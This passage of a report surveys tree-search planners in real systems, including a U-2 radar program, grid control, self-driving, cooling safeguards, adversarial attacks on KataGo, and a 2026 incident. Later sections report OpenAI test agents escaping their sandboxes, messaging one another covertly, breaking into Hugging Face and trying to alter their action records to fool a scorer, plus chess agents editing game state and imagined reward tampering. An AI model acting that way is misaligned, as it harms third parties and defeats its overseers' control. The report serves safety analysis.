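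| Data-centre cooling, 2018 | None | Cooling equipment | Regular operation at several Google sites |
| Building cooling, 2022 | None | Settings of chillers, pumps and towers | Three-month trials at two sites |

DeepMind and Google developed the two cooling controllers separately from the game agents. They are useful for comparison because their developers described the safeguards in detail.

### ARTUµ aboard a U-2

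In December 2020, a U-2 reconnaissance plane flew from Beale Air Force Base in California with a program called ARTUµ operating its radar. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* quotes Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, as writing that "we modified world-leading μZero gaming algorithms" for this task.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, ARTUµ trained on more than half a million simulated runs. The flight was a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike, with another computer algorithm as the adversary. ARTUµ looked for enemy missile launchers while the pilot watched for hostile aircraft, and both needed the same radar. The pilot flew the plane, and Futurism reports that ARTUµ never controlled any weapons.

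ARTUµ's main decision was therefore how to divide the radar's time. Roper said it chose between missile hunting and self-protection "with no pilot override", according to Breaking Defense. The pilot told reporters that, for the most part, he was "still very much the pilot in command", according to Popular Science's *An AI just copiloted a U-2 spyplane for the very first time*. The two accounts are compatible if Roper meant the radar and the pilot meant the aircraft. Engadget reports that ARTUµ also determined where the pilot should fly, but the pilot still had the controls and could presumably have refused. In combat, the radar decision alone could have serious consequences, since a radar searching for launchers may miss an approaching fighter.

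In its announcement, the Air Force did not say how much of MuZero remained in ARTUµ or whether the program searched ahead during the flight, so ARTUµ may have been a live planner or a fixed policy. The Air Force also gave no error rate and described the scenario as "precisely constructed". One successful flight under those conditions is weak evidence of how the program would handle a real mission.

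The laboratory that built ARTUµ designed it to transfer easily to other systems and planned to refine it. *The world's first active duty military AI co-pilot* (Griffin, 2021) announces a "next mission" in its headline, but it comes from a futurist's blog, and the public record does not establish that ARTUµ flew again.

### Switching a simulated power grid

When a transmission line carries too much power, grid operators usually pay some generators to produce less and others to produce more, which is called redispatching. They can also reroute the power by changing how lines connect inside a substation. This switching costs almost nothing, but the number of possible arrangements doubles with every connection in the grid.

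Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, trained an agent to choose switching actions on a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. Each scenario covered a week in five-minute steps. The grid allowed 72,958 actions, too many for their computers, so they kept the 2,000 that a brute-force search had picked most often. They also replaced the value network with a formula based on the assumption that the current overload will continue. A learned value network did worse on their hardware of one GPU and 64 CPU cores.

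| Method | Share of steps survived | Average redispatching and curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | 0 |
| Redispatching and curtailment only | 74.5% | 989 MW |
| Policy network's first choice | 50.4% | 0 |
| Best of the network's top 25, after a simulated test | 65.3% | 0 |
| Full tree search, with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | 0 |
| Network's top five, combined with redispatching | 82.1% | 396 MW |

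Curtailment means limiting the output of wind and solar plants. The combined method kept the grid running longer than redispatching alone and needed 60% less of these costly measures. It also won an international competition for grid-control programs.

The full tree search could look up what would actually happen next in the scenario, which no operator can do, so Dorfer and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound. Their best practical method used tree search only in training. In operation, it took five suggestions from the policy network and tested each with a forecast.

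The scenarios included random line failures, so they were harder than an ordinary week, but an average survival of 82.1% means at least 17.9% of them ended in a blackout. In the simulator, a line can exceed its limit for only a few steps before it disconnects automatically, and an overload above 200% disconnects it at once. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. Dorfer and colleagues suggest using the agent to plan the next day's switching, or to propose actions for a person or a conventional program to check.

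RTE, the French grid operator, supplied the simulator, but neither this project nor a more recent one operated switches on a real grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) used a much smaller model with 14 substations to test which parts of the AlphaZero method matter. With the reward Dorfer's team had designed, the agent survived 92.8% of the time. A simpler reward for staying in operation raised this to 98.4%, while a reward that combined several goals gave only 56%. These figures average the best point in each of several training runs, so they probably overstate every method's performance a little.

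Zetto and colleagues also ran the tree search without learned guidance, and it still survived about 90% of the time. A rival program without tree search, trained by an improved form of the method behind AlphaChip, reached 91.8% after about 100,000 training steps, while the AlphaZero versions needed about 40 million. On a grid this small, most of the performance seems to come from having a good simulator and a suitable reward. It isn't clear whether the same would hold for real networks, which have thousands of substations and lines.

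### A car with five possible commands

Motional, a self-driving car company, has tested tree search on public roads in Las Vegas. In *TreeIRL* (2025), Tomov, Lee and colleagues say they believe this was the first such test and that all earlier driving systems using MCTS had run only in simulation.

The planner controls a car's speed along a fixed lane. At each step it sets the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 metres per second cubed. It looks eight seconds ahead in half-second steps and runs 400 simulations. A neural network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving then picks the most human-like of 100 speed plans produced by the search.

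Motional also tried putting a learned network inside the search, as AlphaZero does. In its tests, a search that used the policy network throughout took 912 milliseconds, but the car needed a new plan every 100 milliseconds. The learned policy was also too cautious, because it had information only about the vehicle directly ahead. The version used on the road gave all five commands equal priors, evaluated each position with a hand-written rule for following other cars, and took 10 milliseconds. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes LeTS-Drive, another vehicle planner with learned networks inside its search, which uses both a policy network and a value network.

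In 268 miles of autonomous driving with TreeIRL, the safety driver took over 15 times for safety reasons, or about once every 18 miles. The rate was once every 8 miles for tree search without the learned scorer and once every 1.4 miles for DriveIRL, an older Motional planner. Tomov and colleagues describe the improvement over DriveIRL as close to two orders of magnitude. That description fits takeovers caused by a vehicle ahead, of which TreeIRL had none, but the improvement across all safety takeovers was about 12-fold. Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement, and simulated replays showed that in many cases there would have been no collision without one. Because serious accidents are rare, 268 miles of driving provides little evidence about them.

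Five commands are far fewer than the moves in Go, and each has only a small effect on its own. Half a second at −2 slows a car that was holding a steady speed by 0.25 metres per second. After seven such steps, or 3.5 seconds, the car is braking at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking the planner allows. It has also lost about 44 km/h, enough to bring a car in city traffic almost to a stop.

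Tomov and colleagues suspect that a build-up of this sort caused harsh braking in some of their road tests. A slower program turned the tree search's plans into movements the car could make. While it worked on one plan, the search ran several more times. Each time, the search planned as if the car had already responded to the previous command, and chose −2 again. By the time the slower program caught up, the latest plan called for sudden, hard braking, even though every command in the sequence was on the permitted list. After the team switched to a faster program, the tree search's harsh braking fell from about once every 5 miles to once every 9.

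A stricter limit on braking would have prevented the worst of this, but the car needs to brake that hard in an emergency. Nothing in the list of commands shows whether the car is braking for an emergency or because of a timing error.

The planner also assumes that other drivers will not react to it. It predicts their paths once and keeps them fixed throughout the search, which saves time. In Go, by contrast, the search tree includes the opponent's possible replies. On a road, a driver behind may brake or change lanes when the car slows, but the plan does not account for this.

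Motional's simulator has the same limitation because it replays recorded traffic. In 19% of its most realistic simulations, a vehicle hit the planner's car from behind, perhaps often because a recorded vehicle cannot slow down for a car that was not there originally. Tomov and colleagues therefore interpret these collisions as a sign of slow driving rather than danger. Front collisions are more informative, and they occurred in 3% of the simulations for TreeIRL and 5% for DriveIRL. The difference between the two planners was much larger on the road than these results suggested.

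### Learning on equipment that cannot be reset

A cooling plant changes more slowly than traffic, so mistakes are easier to correct but learning is slower. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a controller for cooling Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the controller picks the one with the lowest predicted use that satisfies its safety limits. An earlier version, used from 2016, only made recommendations, which staff carried out by hand. The 2018 version controlled the cooling at several data centres directly and reduced energy use by about 30% on average.

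*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the 2018 system as confirmed reinforcement learning. However, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) call their own algorithm reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to the 2018 system. Either way, the 2018 system did not use self-play or tree search.

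Luo and colleagues worked with the equipment company Trane to control the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a large mixed-use building. They had no accurate simulator, so the agent learned from the plants themselves, which produced only about 300 examples a day, whereas AlphaZero learned from millions of games against itself.

Unlike a position in Go, a day of running chillers can't be replayed with different settings. So to compare the agent with Trane's ordinary controller, the team alternated them daily, discarded the first two hours after each change, and matched hours with similar weather and demand. After three months at each site, they estimated savings of 9% and 13%. They couldn't determine which of their design choices had helped, because testing each one would have taken too long.

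The agent also had to experiment on working equipment that served an occupied building. The ordinary controller followed fixed rules, so its records contained few examples of other settings. Networks trained on these records often made no use of the settings and predicted energy use from the other sensor readings alone. The team therefore had the agent explore in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times in a full day of control.

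Sensors were another source of error. In one case, a chiller's own temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor for the building's supply water. The main sensor's limit was 45°F, and the agent learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet it. This was a useful correction if the main sensor was right, but if the main sensor was faulty, the water would have been too warm even though the reading stayed within the limit.

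Some decisions also have effects that last longer than the period the agent predicts. The networks predicted 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore used a hand-written rule to set the number of running chillers.

### What each safeguard stops

The agent in the building trials had to satisfy 59 limits on its settings and 24 on later sensor readings. A computer can check a setting exactly before sending it, but it has to predict future sensor readings, so the team used ten neural networks and added the spread of their predictions to the average as a safety margin. For example, if a temperature must not exceed 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F, the action passes with a spread of 0.3°F but fails with a spread of 0.8°F.

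| Safeguard | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges, such as 40–52°F for a chiller | Any single setting outside the range | Harmful combinations or sequences inside it |
| Predicted limits with an uncertainty margin | Actions that the networks expect to break a limit, or disagree about | Errors that all the networks share |
| Second check by the local control system | Commands that break the site's own limits, whatever caused them | Hazards that nobody wrote into either set of limits |
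| Automatic return to ordinary control | Further decisions by the agent after a detected violation | Effects already under way, or faults the sensors miss |
| Human override | Behaviour that an operator notices in time | Behaviour that is too fast or looks normal |

The building agent also used the spread of the predictions to avoid overrated choices among the roughly 100,000 combinations of settings it considered at each step. When it wasn't exploring, it lowered the score of any action on which the networks disagreed. This works if the networks make different mistakes, but all ten learned from the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could cause the same error in all of them.

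The limits were hard to write. Facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they had never needed to list every such situation in advance. Some of their limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action, so the plant returned to ordinary control. Others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too. The engineers found and relaxed these because they caused visible problems. A missing limit is harder to find because it causes no visible problem until the agent does something the limit should have prevented.

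The second check in Google's data centres ran on site, separately from the cloud-based controller, so a fault in the cloud software could not bypass it. But it could catch only problems that the site's own limits covered. Gamble and Gao also list continuous monitoring and a gradual handover to ordinary control, which prevents a sudden change.

Returning to the ordinary controller works well in a building because that controller is still in place and conditions usually change slowly. In the trials, once someone disabled the agent, a Trane operator had to switch it back on by hand. Motional's cars relied on a person to take over within moments, and the takeovers sometimes caused sudden braking. On a power grid, a severe overload can disconnect a line before an operator reads the alarm.

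Google also kept its 2018 controller within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some energy savings for safety. Gamble and Gao expected to widen that range as the technology matured. Safety would then depend more on the networks' predictions and less on fixed limits.

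## Failures in situations the training did not cover

A network's predictions are most reliable in situations like those it trained on. In self-play, a program trains on positions from games against itself, which are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of all legal positions. It can therefore win nearly all its games and still play terribly in positions it rarely reaches, even when the score it learned from is exactly right.

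In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering the game into familiar positions, while an expert finds the best move in every legal position.

They illustrate the difference with Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose there are 100 heaps of one counter and one heap of two. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every later move then removes one heap, and since 100 is even, the first player takes the last. A program that learns this one opening move is a champion. But if it has to move with the heap of two and 57 single counters left, it should take only one of the two, to leave an even number. An expert has to tell odd from even, but the champion has little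 need to learn this for its own games.

Neural networks have particular trouble learning to tell who is winning in Nim, because changing any one heap can reverse the answer. Zhou and Riis's AlphaZero-style program could handle only boards with fewer than ten heaps. On larger boards, its value network did no better than guessing. Go and chess positions are easier to judge, since part of the board usually gives some clue about who is winning.

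In a solved game, a computer can check every move, so researchers can measure how much worse an agent plays in unfamiliar positions. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four. Its moves matched the solver's choice 79% of the time in 60 complete games, but only 59% of the time in 56 positions reached by random moves. The solver prefers faster wins, so some of the mismatches may have been slower wins rather than mistakes.

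Another version was trained with extra guidance from a solver. In Chomp, a game of removing squares from a grid, this version played all 60 games on a 10 × 11 board without a mistake but chose wrongly in six of 35 random positions. On a 9 × 10 board, it made mistakes in 26 of 60 games but none in 34 random positions, so a perfect result on either test doesn't guarantee a perfect result on the other.

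### Search with a mistaken value network

Search makes up for many of a network's errors by looking ahead to positions that the network evaluates more accurately. It helps less when the network is wrong about most of the positions searched. Zhou and Riis describe a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. One position contained a forced checkmate in five moves, but Leela's policy network gave a higher probability to a different first move, and Leela's search had not found the checkmate after more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say a traditional alpha-beta search would typically find the checkmate almost instantly.

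The averaging in MCTS can also hide a losing move. Suppose the value network gives such a move a 99% chance of winning until the loss is only a few moves away. If 40 out of 4,000 simulations reach the loss, the move's average is still about 98%. More simulations help, because the search gradually concentrates on the opponent's winning replies, but it may take a very large number of them.

### The attacks on KataGo

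KataGo is a superhuman open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversaries could make only legal moves. They trained against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against themselves, and their tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Each adversary started against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

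The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games, although it was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so the team trained a second adversary against the protected version.

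In Go, connected stones form a group, and the opponent captures it by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically estimates that KataGo has more than a 99% chance of winning. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The table shows this adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. A visit is roughly one simulation.

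| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each and could be off by about ten points, but the adversary clearly still wins often. The adversary used just 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

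The adversary loses to human amateurs and beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other players have since used the strategy against several other Go programs.

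Once people understood the weakness, they could exploit it more widely than the adversary program that found it. The adversary did much worse than Pelrine against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

KataGo's developer suggested in the comments on *Go has been un-solved* that the network may evaluate a group's safety with a simple method that passes information about empty points from stone to stone. In a ring, this method could count the same points twice. He estimated that it would work in more than 99.9% of cases, and the training games contained few ring-shaped groups to correct it. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

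### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 visits per move had won all 50 games against the original adversary. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on known attack positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained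 new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
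| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This happens even though the network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

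The defences made attacks harder. Against the program trained for nine rounds, the separately trained attacker almost never won at 4,096 visits. However, the attacker's training used less than 5% of the computing that the defender's did. None of the defended programs was as reliable as a person, who can easily learn to stop the ring attack.

The vision transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it. This is consistent with the developer's point about scarce training examples, since the vision transformer also learned from its own games.

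Training a program to defend against a known attack takes fairly little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many more, or training against a varied population of opponents. They also suggest updating the defender while an attacker is still learning, which would remove the attacker's advantage of practising against a fixed target.

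*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still describes KataGo as exploitable, but it relies on earlier attacks and doesn't show how well the newest networks would defend. It also mentions that ELF OpenGo often misplayed ladders, a pattern that beginners learn, so the ring is not the only simple pattern that a strong Go program has handled badly.

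### What MuZero's model predicts accurately

KataGo's search uses the true rules of Go, but MuZero also has to predict the result of each move. Its learned dynamics model is least accurate for moves unlike those it trained on.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game *Breakout*. The researchers started from situations that MuZero had reached in play, tried every possible sequence of four moves, or eight for the pole, and compared the rewards the model predicted with the actual ones. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. Errors also grew with the number of steps, even for MuZero's usual behaviour.

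Planning is limited in its ability to discover much better strategies, because these may require moves that MuZero rarely makes and that its model evaluates inaccurately. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better strategies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues also removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all moves as equally promising. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search failed completely on the spacecraft and *Breakout*. On the pole task it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with a perfect simulator.

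When the policy network guided the search again, planning improved on the network's own choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but by much less than with a perfect simulator. The policy network helps by keeping the search close to familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. This makes planning safer but less likely to find something new.

Averaging removes some of the model's errors. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures so they could compare its predictions with the real game. In 9 × 9 Go, the predicted values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averages over many steps were more accurate. In the Atari game *Pong*, the errors tended to go in one direction, so averaging made little difference.

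More search improved MuZero's play in Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman*, its performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, probably because errors built up in the model. These were small networks trained with at most 18 simulations per move, so search may become harmful at a different point in a larger system. But engineers can't assume that more search time will make a MuZero-style planner safer.

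Standard MuZero also has no separate estimate of its model's uncertainty, unlike the building controller from the previous section, which used disagreement among ten networks as a warning.

### With and without an opponent

A Go opponent can deliberately steer the game towards a weakness in the agent. In tasks without an opponent, such as video compression, weaknesses come up only by chance, so how often they do matters most.

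Suppose a controller makes a decision every five minutes and fails in one situation in 100,000. It will fail about once a year at one site and about three times a day across 1,000 sites. If someone can create the situation on purpose, the controller may fail every time they try. Running 10,000 random tests would have less than a 10% chance of finding the problem. Go players had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues published their attack on it, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

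Rare situations also tend to cluster. A heatwave or storm can put a power grid into many unfamiliar states in a single day, when mistakes do the most harm. The average failure rate from ordinary weeks is a poor estimate of the failure rate on such a day.

Power grids, markets and battlefields also involve people who may look for weaknesses. An enemy who learned how ARTUµ divided a radar's time could try to make the radar look the wrong way. A trader could learn which orders cause another firm's program to make bad trades. Wang and colleagues mention that similar failures could be dangerous in automated trading and self-driving cars.

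The KataGo results don't show how easy it would be to attack a real system such as a power grid. The adversary had a copy of KataGo and could play unlimited games against it, while someone attacking a grid can't fail thousands of times without being noticed. Keeping the neural network secret would help, but the attacker might practise on a similar system, just as people learned from games against KataGo how to beat other Go programs.

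Other self-play programs are also fragile. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs for poker and other games against an adversary that removed some of their moves. The adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2-fold in a poker game with 50 states to 4.8-fold in one with 5,531 states, and further training did not help the programs recover. The programs named in the paper use simpler learning methods than AlphaZero, and a Go opponent cannot remove legal moves. But in physical systems, options can disappear without an attacker, for example when a valve sticks or a power line fails.

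### Bad play with a correct score

AlphaEvolve received high scores for bad answers when it exploited errors in numerical integration. By contrast, when KataGo loses a ring of stones, its training objective correctly scores the result as a loss, but its value network wrongly predicts a win.

The two failures need different remedies. Better training on ring positions helps KataGo, but MuZero's trouble with slideshows was at least partly a scoring problem, so adding more slideshows to its training data would not have been enough to fix it. When the score is faulty, better training can make a system exploit the fault more effectively.

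Poor results can reveal a failure like KataGo's without a separate measure of success, but often only after the damage is done. A system's own confidence may give little warning, since KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stayed above 99% until just before the capture.

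## The same pursuit of a score with a wider set of actions

Even when KataGo badly misjudges a ring of stones, it can only place another stone or pass. A chess engine can likewise output only legal moves. A program with more kinds of action can raise its score in ways that a chess engine can't, such as by interfering with the game or the software that keeps score.

### Racing boats and chess agents

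OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent from about a decade ago that learned to play a boat-racing video game. It repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing the course. This was specification gaming, but the agent could only control the boat, so the worst result was an unfinished race.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents access to a computer and asked them to beat a chess engine. Sometimes the agents altered the state of the game instead of outplaying the engine. AlphaZero could not win this way because it can only choose from a list of legal chess moves. An agent that can run commands may be able to edit the position like any other data on the computer.

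### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. On the same day, two staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research published a separate investigation (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

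The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to the agents' instructions, any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and intended them to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

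Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified weakness is unusable in 30–40% of the target programs. The agents rarely gave up, and many ran for days. Some found flaws in the software around the sandboxes that let them reach the internet and leave messages for one another. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

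Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

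### A scorer that existed only in the agents' reasoning

An early account by Fortune (2026) explained the attack as a search for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning about what to do next, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked. Words such as "wanted" and "believed" here refer to that written reasoning.

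The agents had already found a shortcut that gave them the flag for any task, so they had little use for an answer key. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for a way to make an improper solution look proper. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% made small alterations as tests. In the cases the investigators examined, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

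OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack did not improve the scores. The usual fix for specification gaming is a stricter scorer, but here the agents acted as if the scorer were stricter than it was. A stricter scorer would have removed the shortcut but not their reason to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's summary puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. But it also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had obtained the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. So the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

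The agents did more than maximize their own scores. To get results that would help others, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

The investigation has weaknesses that matter most for its account of motives. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions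 is missing except where they note it.

### How much the actions explain

| System | Actions it could take | What it did to raise its score | What this affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Legal moves | Played better | The game |
| Boat-racing agent | The boat's controls | Collected the same targets repeatedly | The game |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Programs that ran beside the evaluator | Avoided the correctness check | The test results and Sakana's published claims |
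| Language-model chess agents | Commands on a computer | Altered the state of the game | The game and the data that recorded it |
| OpenAI's agents | Commands in a sandbox, plus whatever its flaws made possible | Tried to study and deceive the scorer | Systems at OpenAI, at Hugging Face and of another company's customer |

The actions available to a system limit what it can affect when it tries to raise its score. Systems further down the table could affect more. The same research model could not have broken into Hugging Face if other software had accepted only legal chess moves from it.

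The last row also shows that this limit can be hard to know. Anyone can read AlphaZero's list of moves, but nobody had a complete list of what OpenAI's agents could do. OpenAI had given them a service for installing software, and flaws in that service let them communicate and reach the internet. An agent with a computer can use any flaw it finds, so its set of actions grows with its skill.

The comparison cannot show that a wider set of actions causes this behaviour, because the systems differ in many other ways. AlphaZero is trained only on its game. OpenAI's agents had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, and could read a research paper about their own test and guess how someone would mark it. If an engineer added computer commands to AlphaZero's list of moves, the program would start by choosing among them almost at random. It would also need a simulator to predict what each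 command does, and might never discover a sequence that raised its score.

Training is another difference. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding software became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced this behaviour. It also suspects that the secret communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the sandbox was faulty but the models had also learned to do things OpenAI did not want.

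The incident provides some evidence that agents with roughly the same available actions behaved differently depending on the task and how long they kept trying. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in similar sandboxes, but only about 1,200 used the main message board, and those had usually received an impossible task. Agents that used an exceptionally large amount of computing for reasoning mainly drove the incident.

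OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected that the activity was unsafe. The company is judging its own safeguards, but Wijk and colleagues, who did not investigate the question, also thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same tasks and vary only the set of permitted actions. Neither METR's investigators nor OpenAI had such a comparison.

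### Rewards from measurements of the world

OpenAI's agents were built on language models, but some researchers want to take reinforcement learning itself from games into the real world. The best-known proposal is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) by David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They predict that new agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience.

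*Welcome to the Era of Experience* divides recent AI into three periods. As TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* explains, AlphaGo belongs to an era of simulation and GPT-3 began an era of human data. The third period, the era of experience, began in 2024 with AlphaProof. AlphaProof is a convenient example for the paper's argument because it learned from an exact checker, which most real-world tasks lack.

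Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on things people can measure, which they call grounded signals. Their examples include profit, exam results, energy consumption and health measurements. An agent rewarded by a single signal would not follow a user's wishes, so they suggest using a neural network to choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

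The agent would learn to increase this reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction would gradually change how the network calculates it. For example, if the agent made the user walk so much that they slept badly, the user could complain and the network could give sleep more weight. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of independent learning in this way.

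According to The Decoder, Silver and Sutton think agents that learn from experience could be safer in some respects. Their reasons are that such an agent can notice unintended consequences, people can correct its reward through feedback, and real-world processes take time, which limits how fast it can improve. They also accept that these agents could be harder to control.

The argument about delay applies well to a building's cooling plant, which changes slowly, but much less to actions on a computer. OpenAI's agents took three days to go from their first messages on the main board to running commands inside another company.

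### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning agents more like MuZero than language models. He strongly disagrees that their plan would make such agents do what people want.

Byrnes's first objection is specification gaming. If a wearable tracker counts steps, an agent could increase its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose the daily reward is one point per 1,000 steps plus one point per hour of sleep. A user who walks 6,000 steps and sleeps for seven hours earns the agent 13 points, but if the shaken tracker records 100,000 steps, the agent gets 107. Capping the step count would reduce the gain from cheating, but using the shaker would still be an easier way to reach the cap than persuading the user to walk.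 Byrnes also gives more violent examples, such as forcing the user to exercise or drugging them to increase their sleep.

MuZero-RC could exploit its quality measure only through its choice of compression settings. An agent needs a much wider set of actions to reach the tracker. User feedback should correct the use of the paint shaker if the user notices it and can still complain. But reported satisfaction is also a measurement, and an agent that can influence the user may be able to raise it without helping them.

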